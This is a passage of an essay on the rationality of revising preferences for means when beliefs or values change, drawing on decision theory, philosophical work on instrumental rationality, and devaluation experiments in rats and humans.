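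Bradley also shows that such a revision is reversible, provided that no possibility's probability has dropped to zero. If the doctor later writes that the word was "non-resistant", the brother can restore his earlier probabilities, or lower the chance of resistance further, and he will prefer penicillin again. He couldn't do this by conditioning if he had become certain of resistance, because conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

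These rules don't apply when the way someone learns something affects them beyond what they learn. Bradley's examples are learning the effects of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, and learning of a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. If the brother discovered the allergy by watching his sister collapse, he might come to dread all injections. A written report of the allergy probably wouldn't have that effect, so the dread isn't a consequence of the information.

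Another complication is that a means-end belief is conditional: it is about what will happen *if* someone does something. Bradley was told that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. This raised his probability of an attack given that there were young, but gave him no reason to change his mind about how many magpies have young. He calls this kind of revision Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. It changes the probability of a result given some condition without changing the probability of the condition itself.

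That seems right for magpies but often fails for actions. If I come to believe that I will be late if I take the bus, I also become less likely to take it. If I hear that someone else is taking the bus, I may infer that they know it's reliable.

In one of Bradley's examples, these effects make a preference change twice. Some friends invite him to the seaside. He likes the seaside and their company, but they will probably go sailing, and he would rather stay at home than sail, so he declines. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping all boats ashore, which makes the trip attractive. But his friends are keen sailors who have probably heard the same news and may have cancelled their trip. He would then be at the seaside alone, which is the worst outcome of all, so he stays at home. The waves made the trip better if his friends went, but they also made it less likely that his friends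 would go. Someone who considered only the first effect would wrongly choose to go.

### Beliefs about results and beliefs about circumstances

Beliefs about results and beliefs about circumstances both affect how much a means is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of each. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents tooth decay may prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may lose that preference if they stop believing it. The example about circumstances is a lottery whose prize is a trip to Florida. The weather affects how much the trip is worth, though not the chances of winning it.

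For beliefs about results, the condition is simple. Let *X* be using fluoride toothpaste and *Y* be having healthy teeth:

Des(*X*) = P(*Y* given *X*) × Des(*X* and *Y*) + P(not *Y* given *X*) × Des(*X* without *Y*)

If *Y* becomes more likely given *X*, the desirability of "*X* and *Y*" gets more weight in the desirability of *X*. So *X* becomes more desirable if the agent prefers "*X* and *Y*" to "*X* without *Y*", and less desirable if they prefer the reverse.

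For beliefs about circumstances, the encyclopedia uses the same comparison. It states that if *X* and *Y* are independent and the agent prefers "*X* and *Y*" to "*X* without *Y*", then *Y* becomes more desirable when *X* becomes more likely. Bradley puts forward the same condition as a conjecture. But it is wrong, as we can see by giving the Florida trip some numbers:

| | Rain in Florida | No rain in Florida |
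|---|---|---|
| Win the trip | 4 | 10 |
| Don't win it | 0 | 0 |

Let *X* be rain and *Y* be winning the trip. A rainy trip is better than no trip when it rains, by 4 to 0. According to the stated condition, then, a worse forecast should make the trip more attractive. To see what really happens, we start from the same averaging formula, this time for *Y*:

Des(*Y*) = P(*X* given *Y*) × Des(*X* and *Y*) + P(not *X* given *Y*) × Des(*Y* without *X*)

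Since *X* and *Y* are independent, P(*X* given *Y*) is just P(*X*):

Des(*Y*) = P(*X*) × Des(*X* and *Y*) + (1 − P(*X*)) × Des(*Y* without *X*)

So *Y* becomes more desirable as *X* becomes more probable only if the agent prefers "*X* and *Y*" to "*Y* without *X*". Here *X* is rain and *Y* is the trip, so we should compare a rainy trip with a dry one. The desirability of the trip is 10 − 6 × P(rain), so it falls from 8.8 when the chance of rain is 0.2 to 5.8 when it is 0.7. The mistake was to compare taking the trip with not taking it, instead of keeping the trip fixed and varying the weather.

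Even the correct condition doesn't determine how strongly someone should want the trip to Florida. Suppose a woman might inherit a fortune, which is worth 100 to her. Without the fortune, winning the trip is worth 10 and not winning is worth 0. With it, winning raises the total only from 100 to 101, because she could easily pay for the trip herself. As the inheritance becomes more likely, "I win the trip" becomes more desirable, because she is more likely to be rich as well as in Florida, but the desirability of "I don't win the trip" rises even faster. The difference that winning makes shrinks from 10 toward 1, so she should care less about the draw.

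Choice therefore depends on whether *Y* adds more when *X* is true than when *X* is false. In the Florida case, the trip adds 4 in the rain and 10 otherwise, so a worse forecast weakens the preference for winning. Bradley's formal derivation leads to this test rather than to his conjecture, because his scale measures what a piece of news adds to what the agent already expects.

The two kinds of belief are not entirely separate. We could describe the laboratory's report as news about a circumstance, since the infection is resistant whether or not anyone gives the sister penicillin. We could also describe it as news about results, since it lowers her chance of living if she gets the drug. Both descriptions give 0.6(1 − *r*). Which description we use depends on whether our list of events includes resistance.

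### Preferences without numbers

People rarely have exact probabilities and utilities, so some logicians model preference change using only rankings. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* uses two rankings of possible worlds, one by how plausible they are and the other by how good they are for the agent. In one version of the model, the agent prefers doing something if the most plausible worlds in which they do it are better than the most plausible worlds in which they don't.

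Their main example is someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi and then learns that the fish is old. This person's ranking of worlds by goodness is:

1. eating fresh sushi
2. not eating, whether the fish is fresh or old
3. eating old sushi

At first, the worlds a diner considers most plausible are those where the fish is fresh, and in those worlds eating the sushi is better than not eating it. After the diner hears news about the fish, the most plausible worlds are those where it is old, and not eating is better. The diner's ranking of worlds by goodness hasn't changed, and the diner would still rather eat fresh sushi than none.

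The model leaves out risks that matter because its agent considers only the most plausible worlds. Most people would refuse the sushi if it had a one in ten chance of making them very ill, but this agent will eat it as long as fresh fish is more plausible than old fish.

Lang and van der Torre also consider the principle that an agent's preferences should stay the same when it learns something it already expected. They prove this only under certain assumptions about how the agent revises the plausibility ranking, and it fails for the brother. Suppose he already thinks the infection is resistant with a probability of 0.8. Penicillin still offers a gain of 0.12, which exceeds the loss of 0.06 from giving it. If a test then supports what he expected and raises the probability to 0.99, the gain falls to 0.006 and he should now prefer to withhold the drug.

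Another of their principles is that people who want something still prefer it after learning that they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants to be rich and becomes rich, and notes that in Jeffrey's theory the desire may no longer apply. Once the person is certain of being rich, being poor has a probability of zero, so Jeffrey's formula gives it no desirability to compare with that of being rich. The rankings handle such cases better, because they allow the brother to be glad that the sister's infection cleared even when he is certain that it did.

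Cadilhac and colleagues use a network that records what each of a person's preferences depends on. Suppose someone wants to go shopping and would rather go by car than by bus, but then hears that all the car parks are full. Under their rule, she should "normally" start to prefer the bus if it would help her get to the shops and now has the higher expected utility.

They say "normally" because the network records that she prefers the car but not by how much. Suppose the full car parks leave her with a 0.5 chance of getting to the shops by car and a 0.9 chance by bus. If a shopping trip is worth 10 by car and 6 by bus, the bus has the higher expected value, at 5.4 to the car's 5. If the trip is worth 10 by car and only 5 by bus, the car has the higher expected value, at 5 to the bus's 4.5. Both valuations fit her original preference for the car. She therefore has some freedom in how she reacts,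 but only because her preference was vague to begin with, and she would lose that freedom if its strength were specified.

### Options that nobody had thought of

Conditioning requires the agent to already have a probability and a desirability for whatever she learns, but people sometimes discover things they had never considered. Cadilhac and colleagues describe someone who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and learns about turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish has turmeric. She had no earlier preference "given turmeric" to adopt, because she didn't have the concept.

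Lang and van der Torre's model can't describe this discovery either, because its vocabulary is fixed in advance. The *Preference Logic* entry describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's theory, which includes an operation for adding a new alternative, but Cadilhac and colleagues object that the theory leaves out beliefs. In their own model, the vocabulary can grow. The soup-eater's network starts with preferences for fish over soup and coffee over tea. After the discovery, it contains a preference for soup over fish when there is turmeric and for fish over soup when there isn't, and it keeps the preference for coffee over tea. The revision rule keeps as many old preferences as possible and, when it has to drop some, starts with those that depend on other preferences.

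Sometimes the rule doesn't determine which preferences to drop. Suppose a patient prefers penicillin to a second antibiotic, and the second antibiotic to no treatment. Then she comes to prefer no treatment to penicillin. She could restore consistency by moving the second antibiotic to the top of her ranking or to the bottom. The two changes are equally small, so under the rule she keeps neither of her old preferences, only the new one.

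But if we know why she changed her mind, we can usually tell where the second antibiotic should rank. If she found out she is allergic to penicillin, it should go to the top. If she found out her infection is harmless, it should stay below penicillin, assuming she originally ranked it lower because of its side effects. A ranking of means alone doesn't include the reasons behind it. Someone who knows their terminal values and means-end beliefs can work out the whole ranking again.

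For the same reason, discovering a new means is easier to deal with than discovering a new kind of outcome. Suppose a doctor tells the brother about bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, which he has never heard of. None of his existing probabilities cover this treatment, so he can't estimate its success by conditioning. He has to rely on the doctor, who says it would give his sister a 0.95 chance of living. But he doesn't need any new utilities. He already values her survival at 1, so he can rank the treatment above penicillin. The soup-eater, by contrast, has to decide how much she likes something new. Cadilhac and colleagues count this as a change in what she wants for its own sake, though if all she ever wanted was tasty food, she has only found a new way to get it.

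## Whether rationality requires the change

The argument that the brother should stop preferring penicillin assumes that his preference *should* keep up with his values and beliefs. Hume seems to say something similar in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He writes that actions he wills only because he thinks they will cause some good "must become indifferent to me" as soon as he discovers that they won't. Likewise, he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops once someone convinces him he is mistaken.

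The word "must" could express a law of psychology or a rule of reason, and the text better supports the psychological reading. Hume writes that when we see that a means is insufficient, our passions yield "without any opposition". He also explains the change causally, saying that desire for an object spreads to whatever we believe would bring it about, so when we lose the belief, the desire no longer reaches the means.

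Hume's account of error also supports this reading. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when they choose insufficient means because they have misjudged cause and effect. But he holds that, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. If the brother accepts the laboratory's report and still wants to give his sister penicillin, he no longer misjudges anything, so by Hume's standard he isn't being unreasonable. Hume predicts that nobody will be in this position, but his account gives him no grounds for criticising anyone who is.

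Whether people behave as Hume predicts is a matter for experiments. What is wrong with someone who doesn't is a philosophical question.

### A false belief or a faulty preference

The philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a woman who mistakes petrol for gin can help locate the fault. If a friend tells her what is in the bottle and she no longer wants it, only her belief was at fault. But suppose she believes the friend and still wants to mix the petrol with tonic, although she only ever wanted the drink for the gin. Something is still wrong, even though all her beliefs are now true.

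In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) distinguishes three ways to assess an action against an agent's own values. We can ask whether the action would achieve the agent's ends in the world as the agent believes it to be, as the agent could reasonably believe it to be, or as it is. Below, we apply these three tests to four versions of the case.

| The woman wants to mix the drink, and... | Would it serve her end if her beliefs were true? | If reasonable beliefs were true? | In fact? |
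|---|---|---|---|
| she believes it is gin, with no sign that it is petrol | Yes | Yes | No |
| she believes it is gin, though it smells of petrol | Yes | No | No |
| she knows it is petrol | No | No | No |
| she believes a friend who says it is petrol, but the friend is lying and it is gin | No | No | Yes |

In the first version she is merely unlucky, and in the second she has ignored evidence, but in both her preference fits her beliefs. In the third and fourth versions it doesn't, and Hubin calls acting this way "a special kind of practical error". In the fourth she would get her gin and tonic by luck, but she would still be making the error.

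An adviser who knows what is in the bottle should base the advice on the facts. Hubin points out that someone asking for advice wants to know what will achieve their ends, rather than what would achieve them if their beliefs were true. So "you shouldn't drink that" can be good advice to a woman who is being perfectly rational.

### Can anyone break the rule?

If failing to change one's preferences is an error, people must be able to make it. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that Hume can't allow for a similar error, failing to take the means to one's ends. Hubin quotes the main steps of her argument. She holds that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. On her reading, Hume takes a person's end to be whatever they want most, and judges what they want most by what they do. Anyone who neglects the means to an end then shows that they wanted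 something else more. So nobody can violate the principle of taking the means to one's ends, and it can't guide anybody.

Korsgaard considers two ways Hume's followers could avoid this objection by distinguishing people's ends from what they actually pursue. They could say that a person's ends are what the person has reason to want, but that would allow reason to judge ends. Or they could say that ends are what the person "really" wants, even when tempted by something else. They would then need a requirement to pursue what one really wants, which is not a requirement about means. She concludes that reason can't require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires some ends. It need not require every end that people pursue, so the driver is still free not to want chocolate.

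Hubin agrees that a useful norm must be able to demand something that people wouldn't do anyway. He compares a theory whose norms never do this to the king in *The Little Prince*, who promises to command the sun to set and then waits until the evening to do it. But he blames the problem on the assumption that behaviour settles what people prefer. In his example, Arnold pays a dollar to enter a jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, another for the swimming pool, and another to return to the jacuzzi. His payments look like those of someone with circular preferences, who pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, but Arnold is enjoying himself. We can tell the two apart only if preferences are more than patterns of behaviour.

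Once we drop that assumption, people can easily fail to serve their own ends. Hubin describes Amelia, who wants above all to have a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she expects this to make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her mother would work. She therefore has reason to change what she pursues, although Hubin doesn't call her irrational unless she believes the change would serve her ends better.

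This leaves the question of why her ends should count for anything. Hubin answers with an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if it passes the tests set by the legal system's basic rule, but the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it. Similarly, Hubin holds that an action is "rationally advisable" for someone if it bears the right relation to what they value for its own sake, and that those values need no approval from reason. The drawback is that calling an action rationally advisable doesn't recommend it in any wider sense. Hubin would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them.

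I think Hubin successfully answers the charge that nobody could break the rule. But his reply doesn't give Korsgaard the kind of authority she was looking for, one that people have to respect whatever they value.

In *Against All Reason*, Finlay accepts that a norm must be possible to violate and concludes that no norm requires people to take the means to their ends. He first looks for the most reasonable version of such a norm. It shouldn't demand means that a person doesn't know about or can't carry out. It should also allow people to give up an end. For example, a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, but finds he could get one only by stealing it, should be free to drop the idea. In the version Finlay settles on, someone who intends an end and believes an act is necessary for it must either intend the act or stop intending the end.

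Finlay then argues that nobody can break this rule, because to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about. If someone intends to spot a kitten on a dark floor, and believes that turning on the light is the only way, they will direct their efforts at turning on the light. If a smoker resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette, Finlay can't imagine that the smoker still has that intention. The smoker has abandoned the resolution, or replaced it with a resolution that this cigarette will be the last, though he may still *wish* he could stop.

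Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks something like this is nearly true of simple ends. If I don't reach for the glass on my desk, I can hardly have the end of drinking from it now. But most ends involve many attitudes and dispositions over a long period, and some of these can persist while others fail. Guilt and inner conflict may show that the smoker still has the end of giving up. Finlay replies that people can feel guilty about failing to do what they only wanted to do, or only thought they ought to do. The dispute is partly about how much of an intention can be missing before it stops being one, and I doubt the examples can settle it.

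Even if Finlay is right, his argument covers only people who neglect a necessary means. It doesn't show that nobody can cling to a useless one. Intending to save his sister may commit the brother to intending whatever he thinks is necessary, but it doesn't stop him from also wanting to give her a drug that he knows won't work. (One could insist that he must now want this for its own sake, but that would be a further claim about how to describe him.)

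### Means-end coherence and its scope

Most philosophers who think that people can break a rule about means have in mind means-end coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it carefully. A person violates it if, at one and the same time, the person:

- intends an end
- believes that they will achieve the end only if they now intend a certain means
- does not intend that means

Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that flying would get them there can still coherently refuse to fly, because they could go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows she will cause, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new student who intends to get a doctorate need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention later. The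 encyclopedia reports Raz's remark that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may therefore be very rare.

There are two ways to read the requirement:

Narrow scope: *if* you intend the end and have the belief, *then* rationality requires you to intend the means.

Wide scope: rationality requires that *if* you intend the end and have the belief, you intend the means.

On the narrow reading, a person who intends an end and believes that intending some means is necessary for it is rationally required to intend that means. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", because the ruler's own intention and belief would make the murder something he ought to intend. On the wide reading, rationality requires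 him either to intend the murder or to give up the intention to stay in power or the belief, so he can satisfy the requirement by no longer intending to stay in power.

On the wide reading, an incoherent person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the means-end belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* reports the objection that this reading wrongly treats all three alike. Dropping the belief seems less rational than intending the means or dropping the end. Dropping the end can also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

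Evidence explains much of the difference. Suppose the brother intends to save his sister, believes he will do so only if he intends to inject her with penicillin, and can't bring himself to intend it because he hates needles. He could become coherent by persuading himself that she will recover without the drug, but that would go against his evidence. He has good grounds for thinking that she needs penicillin, and his dislike of needles has no bearing on whether she does. If he instead discovered that his belief had been a guess, dropping it might be the best response.

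Once the evidence has ruled out that option, he can still become coherent by intending the injection or by giving up on saving her. Neither coherence nor the evidence about penicillin determines which he should do. Giving up would plainly be worse, but that is because her life matters more than his discomfort. In the case of the stolen ring, giving up the end is the better choice. I therefore don't think that allowing people to give up their ends is a defect in the wide reading.

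### Does incoherence give anyone a reason to change?

Someone can violate a requirement of coherence without having a reason to comply with it, just as someone can break the rules of a game without having a reason to play. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that there may be no reason to be coherent as such. A reason for a belief suggests that the belief is true, while a reason for an intention counts in favor of the intended act. It is hard to see what single reason could apply to a combination of the two. A general habit of coherence may be useful, but that doesn't give someone a reason to be coherent on each occasion.

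Kolodny suggests that coherence only seems to have authority. When we tell someone they are incoherent, we are pointing out what they already think they have reason to do, and they may be wrong about having that reason.

Raz reaches a similar view from the case of a would-be murderer, who can't give himself a reason to buy poison just by making someone's death his goal. Raz argues that even the wide reading of means-end coherence would give the would-be murderer such a reason, because if he has a reason either to drop the goal or to buy the poison, then buying it is one way of doing what he has reason to do.

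The philosopher John Broome objects to this form of inference. Someone who has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon could do so by eating lunch or by committing suicide, and he thinks they plainly have no reason to commit suicide. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz replies that reasons against an act, however strong, don't show that there is no reason for it. Mentioning such a reason may sound absurd only because other reasons so heavily outweigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply also weakens Raz's own case, because a defender of coherence could likewise say that the murderer has a reason to buy poison, but that other reasons heavily outweigh it.

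Raz's own solution is to deny that anyone has a reason to avoid incoherence as such. He compares discovering incoherence to discovering a contradiction among one's beliefs, which shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. Someone who gave up all of them might lose several true beliefs. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, had traced means-end incoherence to a contradiction of this kind. Someone who intends an end must believe that it is possible. If they also believe that it is possible only if they intend a certain means, and know that they don't intend that means, their beliefs contradict each other. Raz doubts that this explains what is wrong with the incoherence, because a false belief that an end is possible normally does harm by leading people to waste effort on it, and the incoherent person isn't making any effort.

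He thinks the fault is an "executive defect": the person isn't functioning well as an agent, even if the result happens to be good. The same defects, such as weakness of will and chronic indecision, also prevent people from adopting ends they know they should adopt. This is why he calls instrumental rationality a myth. He accepts that there are reasons to take means, but says they come from the value of what the means would achieve, and that people fail to respond to other reasons in the same ways.

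Jonathan Way replies that intending an end without intending the means wastes mental effort, such as keeping track of one's progress. Michael Bratman replies that coherence is part of governing oneself, which people have reason to do for its own sake. A third reply is that incoherent people always have some particular attitude that they ought to change anyway, but this seems wrong when more than one choice is reasonable. Suppose a shopper intends to take the left of two equally good cans of beans, but doesn't intend to reach for it. She could reasonably have or lack either intention, so her only mistake is having the first without the second.

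### Keeping a means that doesn't work

Even if means-end coherence gives people reasons, the brother who keeps his preference for penicillin doesn't violate it. People violate it when they intend an end but not a means they believe necessary for it. The brother intends that his sister live, and we can suppose that he intends everything he believes necessary for this, such as keeping her on oxygen. He then meets the requirement, even though he still wants to give her a drug that he knows is useless.

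It also isn't enough to point out that his reason for giving penicillin has gone, because having no reason to do something isn't the same as having a reason not to do it. In one of Raz's examples, someone has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island and therefore a reason to buy a plane ticket. If an air strike grounds all the flights, he no longer has a reason to buy one. But if the ticket were free, he might have no reason against getting it either.

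Philosophers have noticed that means-end coherence is incomplete. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, calls his version of it weak and says that a full account would presumably include further principles. Smith, in *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, argues that instrumental rationality is a matter of coherence between a person's means-end beliefs and non-instrumental desires, and that it is a mistake to focus on intentions. His account lets us assess wishes that nobody can act on, such as the brother's wish, while abroad, that the infection clear. But a requirement to want what serves one's ends doesn't forbid wanting things that fail to serve them.

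At least three rules might forbid it. We can test them on two versions of the brother. Both are certain that the infection is resistant, and both want to give penicillin only in order to save their sister. For the first, the drug is free and harmless, so the expected utility is 0.3 whether he gives it or not. For the second, the treatment has a disutility of 0.06, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.24.

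**Do not hold a preference on a ground you have given up.** This rule condemns both brothers, and it explains why there seems to be something wrong even when the preference costs nothing. We can state the conflict as a combination of attitudes that each brother has at one time:

- he prefers giving the drug to withholding it
- he thinks that giving it is worth preferring only if it helps her to survive
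- he believes that it doesn't help her to survive

This is a counterpart to means-end coherence that applies to useless means. He could resolve the conflict by dropping the preference or by coming to value giving the drug in some other way. Changing his belief would also resolve it, but the laboratory's report rules that out.

The rule doesn't cover someone who keeps a preference but no longer has any view about what it is for. Suppose the brother still prefers to give penicillin but no longer thinks of it as a way to save her. He isn't relying on any ground, so he isn't relying on one he has given up. Whether that is a fault depends on whether preferences need grounds, and Hume held that ultimate preferences don't. The rule also treats both brothers alike, although the second is doing something worse.

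The rule that your present preferences should match your present expected utilities explains the difference. The second brother prefers an option worth 0.24 to one worth 0.30, so if he acts on his preference, he does worse by his own values. The cost of the treatment gives him a reason to change his mind, which we can explain without a special reason for coherence.

The first brother's options are tied. Under the rule, he may give the drug, since he loses nothing by it, but he should be indifferent. This requirement may be less fussy than it seems, because someone who really prefers one option to another will normally accept a small disadvantage to get it. If the first brother would accept a treatment with a disutility of 0.001, he is disposed to make the second brother's mistake on a smaller scale. If he wouldn't accept any disutility, he has little more than a habit of breaking ties in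 favour of penicillin, and it is hard to see why he should get rid of it.

The rule works only if we can identify the second brother's utilities without relying on the preference we are assessing. Otherwise we could add 0.07 to the utility of every outcome in which he gives penicillin. Giving it would then be worth 0.31 to him, and his preference would satisfy the rule. Hubin found this problem in theories that derive preferences from behaviour.

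**One rule is to revise preferences by conditioning.** Before the report, both brothers already thought penicillin would not be worth preferring if the infection were resistant. Once they heard the report, the rule required them to conclude that penicillin was not worth preferring. Neither did, so both violated the rule.

But it does so only because their earlier views were sensible. A third brother might have thought, against all his evidence, that penicillin works just as well on resistant infections. Conditioning carries earlier mistakes forward, so if he conditions on the report, he will follow the rule and go on preferring penicillin. If the report instead makes him think again and realise that the drug can't work, he will change his preference for the better but break the rule.

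### Rules for a moment and rules over time

The third brother's case raises the question of whether people's past attitudes matter to what is rational for them now. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time depend on their mental state at that time, and that past attitudes matter only through their effects on that state, for instance by leaving memories. He adds that people's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

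Hedden starts with an apparent counterexample. Fickle Frank is a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without getting any new evidence. At a conference, a dozen physicists hold a dozen different views. Frank seems irrational and the physicists at the conference don't, which suggests that people must keep their views in line with their own earlier views but not with those of others. Hedden instead attributes the contrast to evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists all had the same evidence, Hedden holds, they too ought to agree.

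One of Hedden's arguments against conditioning involves a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. If the copy in Los Angeles learns something new, then under conditioning she should start from the original woman's probabilities only if they are the same person. But we can work out what she should believe from the evidence she has now, without settling who she is. He would therefore replace conditioning with a rule that people's beliefs should fit their present evidence.

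Hedden's paper deals only with beliefs and leaves preferences for later work, but we can try the same approach on the brother. We can compare him with a man who now has the same attitudes but never believed that penicillin would work. Each wants to give his sister penicillin only to save her, and each thinks it won't. Only the brother has failed to respond to news, yet the same thing seems to be wrong with both men, and we can describe it without mentioning the past. This supports the rule about grounds, stated as a conflict between attitudes held at one time, over the rule about conditioning.

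Rules governing preferences over time seem more useful for a brother who keeps switching his sister between two equally good antibiotics, but his present expected utilities already favour continuing with the drug she has started. If he changes his mind every day, she never completes a course, and each interruption lowers her chances. His expected utilities permit him to switch only when switching does no harm, and then I can't see what he would be doing wrong.

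A harder problem is that revising one's attitudes takes time. Just after he hangs up with the laboratory, the brother may believe that the drug is useless but not yet have changed his preference. It seems harsh to call him irrational while he is still taking in the news. Abelard Podgorski has argued that rationality also governs mental processes that extend over time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on people's attitudes at a single time. Hedden's substitute for conditioning also has problems. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that someone's attitudes at one time can support conflicting accounts of what their evidence is.

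The two approaches disagree about forgetting. Suppose the brother writes himself a note to give his sister penicillin, then hears by phone that the infection is resistant. By the next morning he has forgotten the call, and when he finds the note he wants to give her the drug. He was once certain that it was useless and has learned nothing to the contrary, so by the rule of conditioning he should still be certain. But the note is now his best evidence, and it suggests that the drug will help. I think his memory has failed him and his preference is rational.

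## What people and animals do when a means stops working

Hume expected people to stop wanting a means as soon as they learned that it didn't work. Psychologists have tested similar predictions on rats and people. A rat that presses a lever for food can lose its reason to press if the food loses its appeal or if pressing no longer affects how much food arrives. Experimenters can produce either change alone and then count how often the rat presses.

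### When the food loses its appeal

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group to dislike the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the first group pressed it less than the control group did. This happened in two experiments, one that presented the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session.

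Later tests showed that the two groups' dislikes were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The lever also delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned to leave it alone by pressing it and getting food they disliked. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now unpleasant.

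The experimenters created the dislike by making the rats ill with lithium chloride after they ate. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) compares two accounts of what a rat learns from this. On one account, the food becomes a sign of coming illness, so the rat has in effect learned what the food leads to. On the other, the rat works less for the food only after tasting it again and finding it disgusting. Several earlier experiments supported the second account. After a single illness, rats pressed less for the sugar solution only if they had tasted it again. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for the food even without tasting it again.

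Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because some actions come closer to the reward than others. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after training. The other eight received it six hours later, which in earlier experiments had not put rats off the sugar. In a test the next day, with no sugar on offer, the first group performed the second action less often than the other group but the first action just as often. In another experiment, every rat became ill straight after training, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again made the rats perform the first action less often but did not affect how often they performed the second.

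An agent that calculated values backwards from the end would not behave like this. If the sugar is no longer worth pulling the chain for, it isn't worth pressing the lever for either, since the press has to come before the pull. The rats dropped both actions once the sugar was delivered again, so they could learn that the whole sequence was pointless, but the loss of value took longer to affect the earlier step.

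### When the lever stops making a difference

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free‐Operant Behavior*, trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. He kept the reward the same but changed how pressing affected the chance of getting it. His equipment delivered water with one probability in any second when the rat pressed, and with a separate probability in any second when it didn't.

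Suppose the probability of water is 0.05 with a press and zero without one. Pressing is then worth 5% of a drink. If the experimenter raises the probability without a press to 0.05 as well, water still follows a press as often as before, but pressing is now worth nothing because the rat is just as likely to get water by sitting still.

At first, pressing strongly raised the chance of water for all of Hammond's rats. They pressed less when he weakened this link, removed it or made it negative. When he removed it, water became just as likely without a press as with one. Each press was still as likely as before to bring water, so a lack of reward for pressing can't explain why those rats slowed down. They responded to the difference that pressing made to their chance of getting water, which is what instrumental value measures.

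However, the rats went on pressing and drinking under the new arrangement, so they could have adjusted gradually by trial and error. The free water may also have made them less thirsty. Adams and Dickinson's test was stricter because it gave the rats no chance to relearn. An equally strict test of a broken link would have to show subjects that an action no longer works before they try it again, which is easier with people than with animals.

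### Habits in rats

Adams reported in 1982 that rats with long training kept pressing a lever for food that had lost its appeal, while rats with less training did not. Psychologists call such a response a habit, meaning that a cue triggers it whether or not the animal currently wants the result. They call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on what result the animal expects from the action and how much it currently wants that result.

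Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training produces habits because the rat stops getting evidence that food depends on pressing, not because of the amount of training itself. Early in training, the rat sometimes presses more and gets more food, and sometimes presses less and gets less. During long training it stops experiencing this variation. Even brief training tends to produce habits if the rate of reward depends only weakly on how fast the rat presses, which supports this explanation.

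Failing to adjust isn't always a sign of habit, though. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats to press a lever for food, for 2, 8 or 16 days. Before a three-minute test, the rats spent an hour eating either ordinary chow or the food they had worked for. Only the 8-day rats pressed less after eating the food they had worked for than after eating chow. The 16-day rats look like Adams's. The 2-day rats can hardly have had an ingrained habit, but they may not yet have learned which food the lever produced, in which case they had no means-end belief to act on.

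### The search for habits in people

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that people also become less flexible with practice. Thirty-two people who liked chocolate and corn chips pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos in a brain scanner. Each snack had its own key and abstract picture. Half the participants did two eight-minute sessions on one day, and half did twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one snack until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards.

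After excluding one outlier, the researchers analyzed 16 people with one day of training and 15 with three. Both groups' ratings of the snack they were tired of had fallen by similar amounts. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group pressed about as much for it as for the other one, apparently working for food they no longer wanted.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time.

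| What people worked for | Participants | Training compared | How the incentive ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
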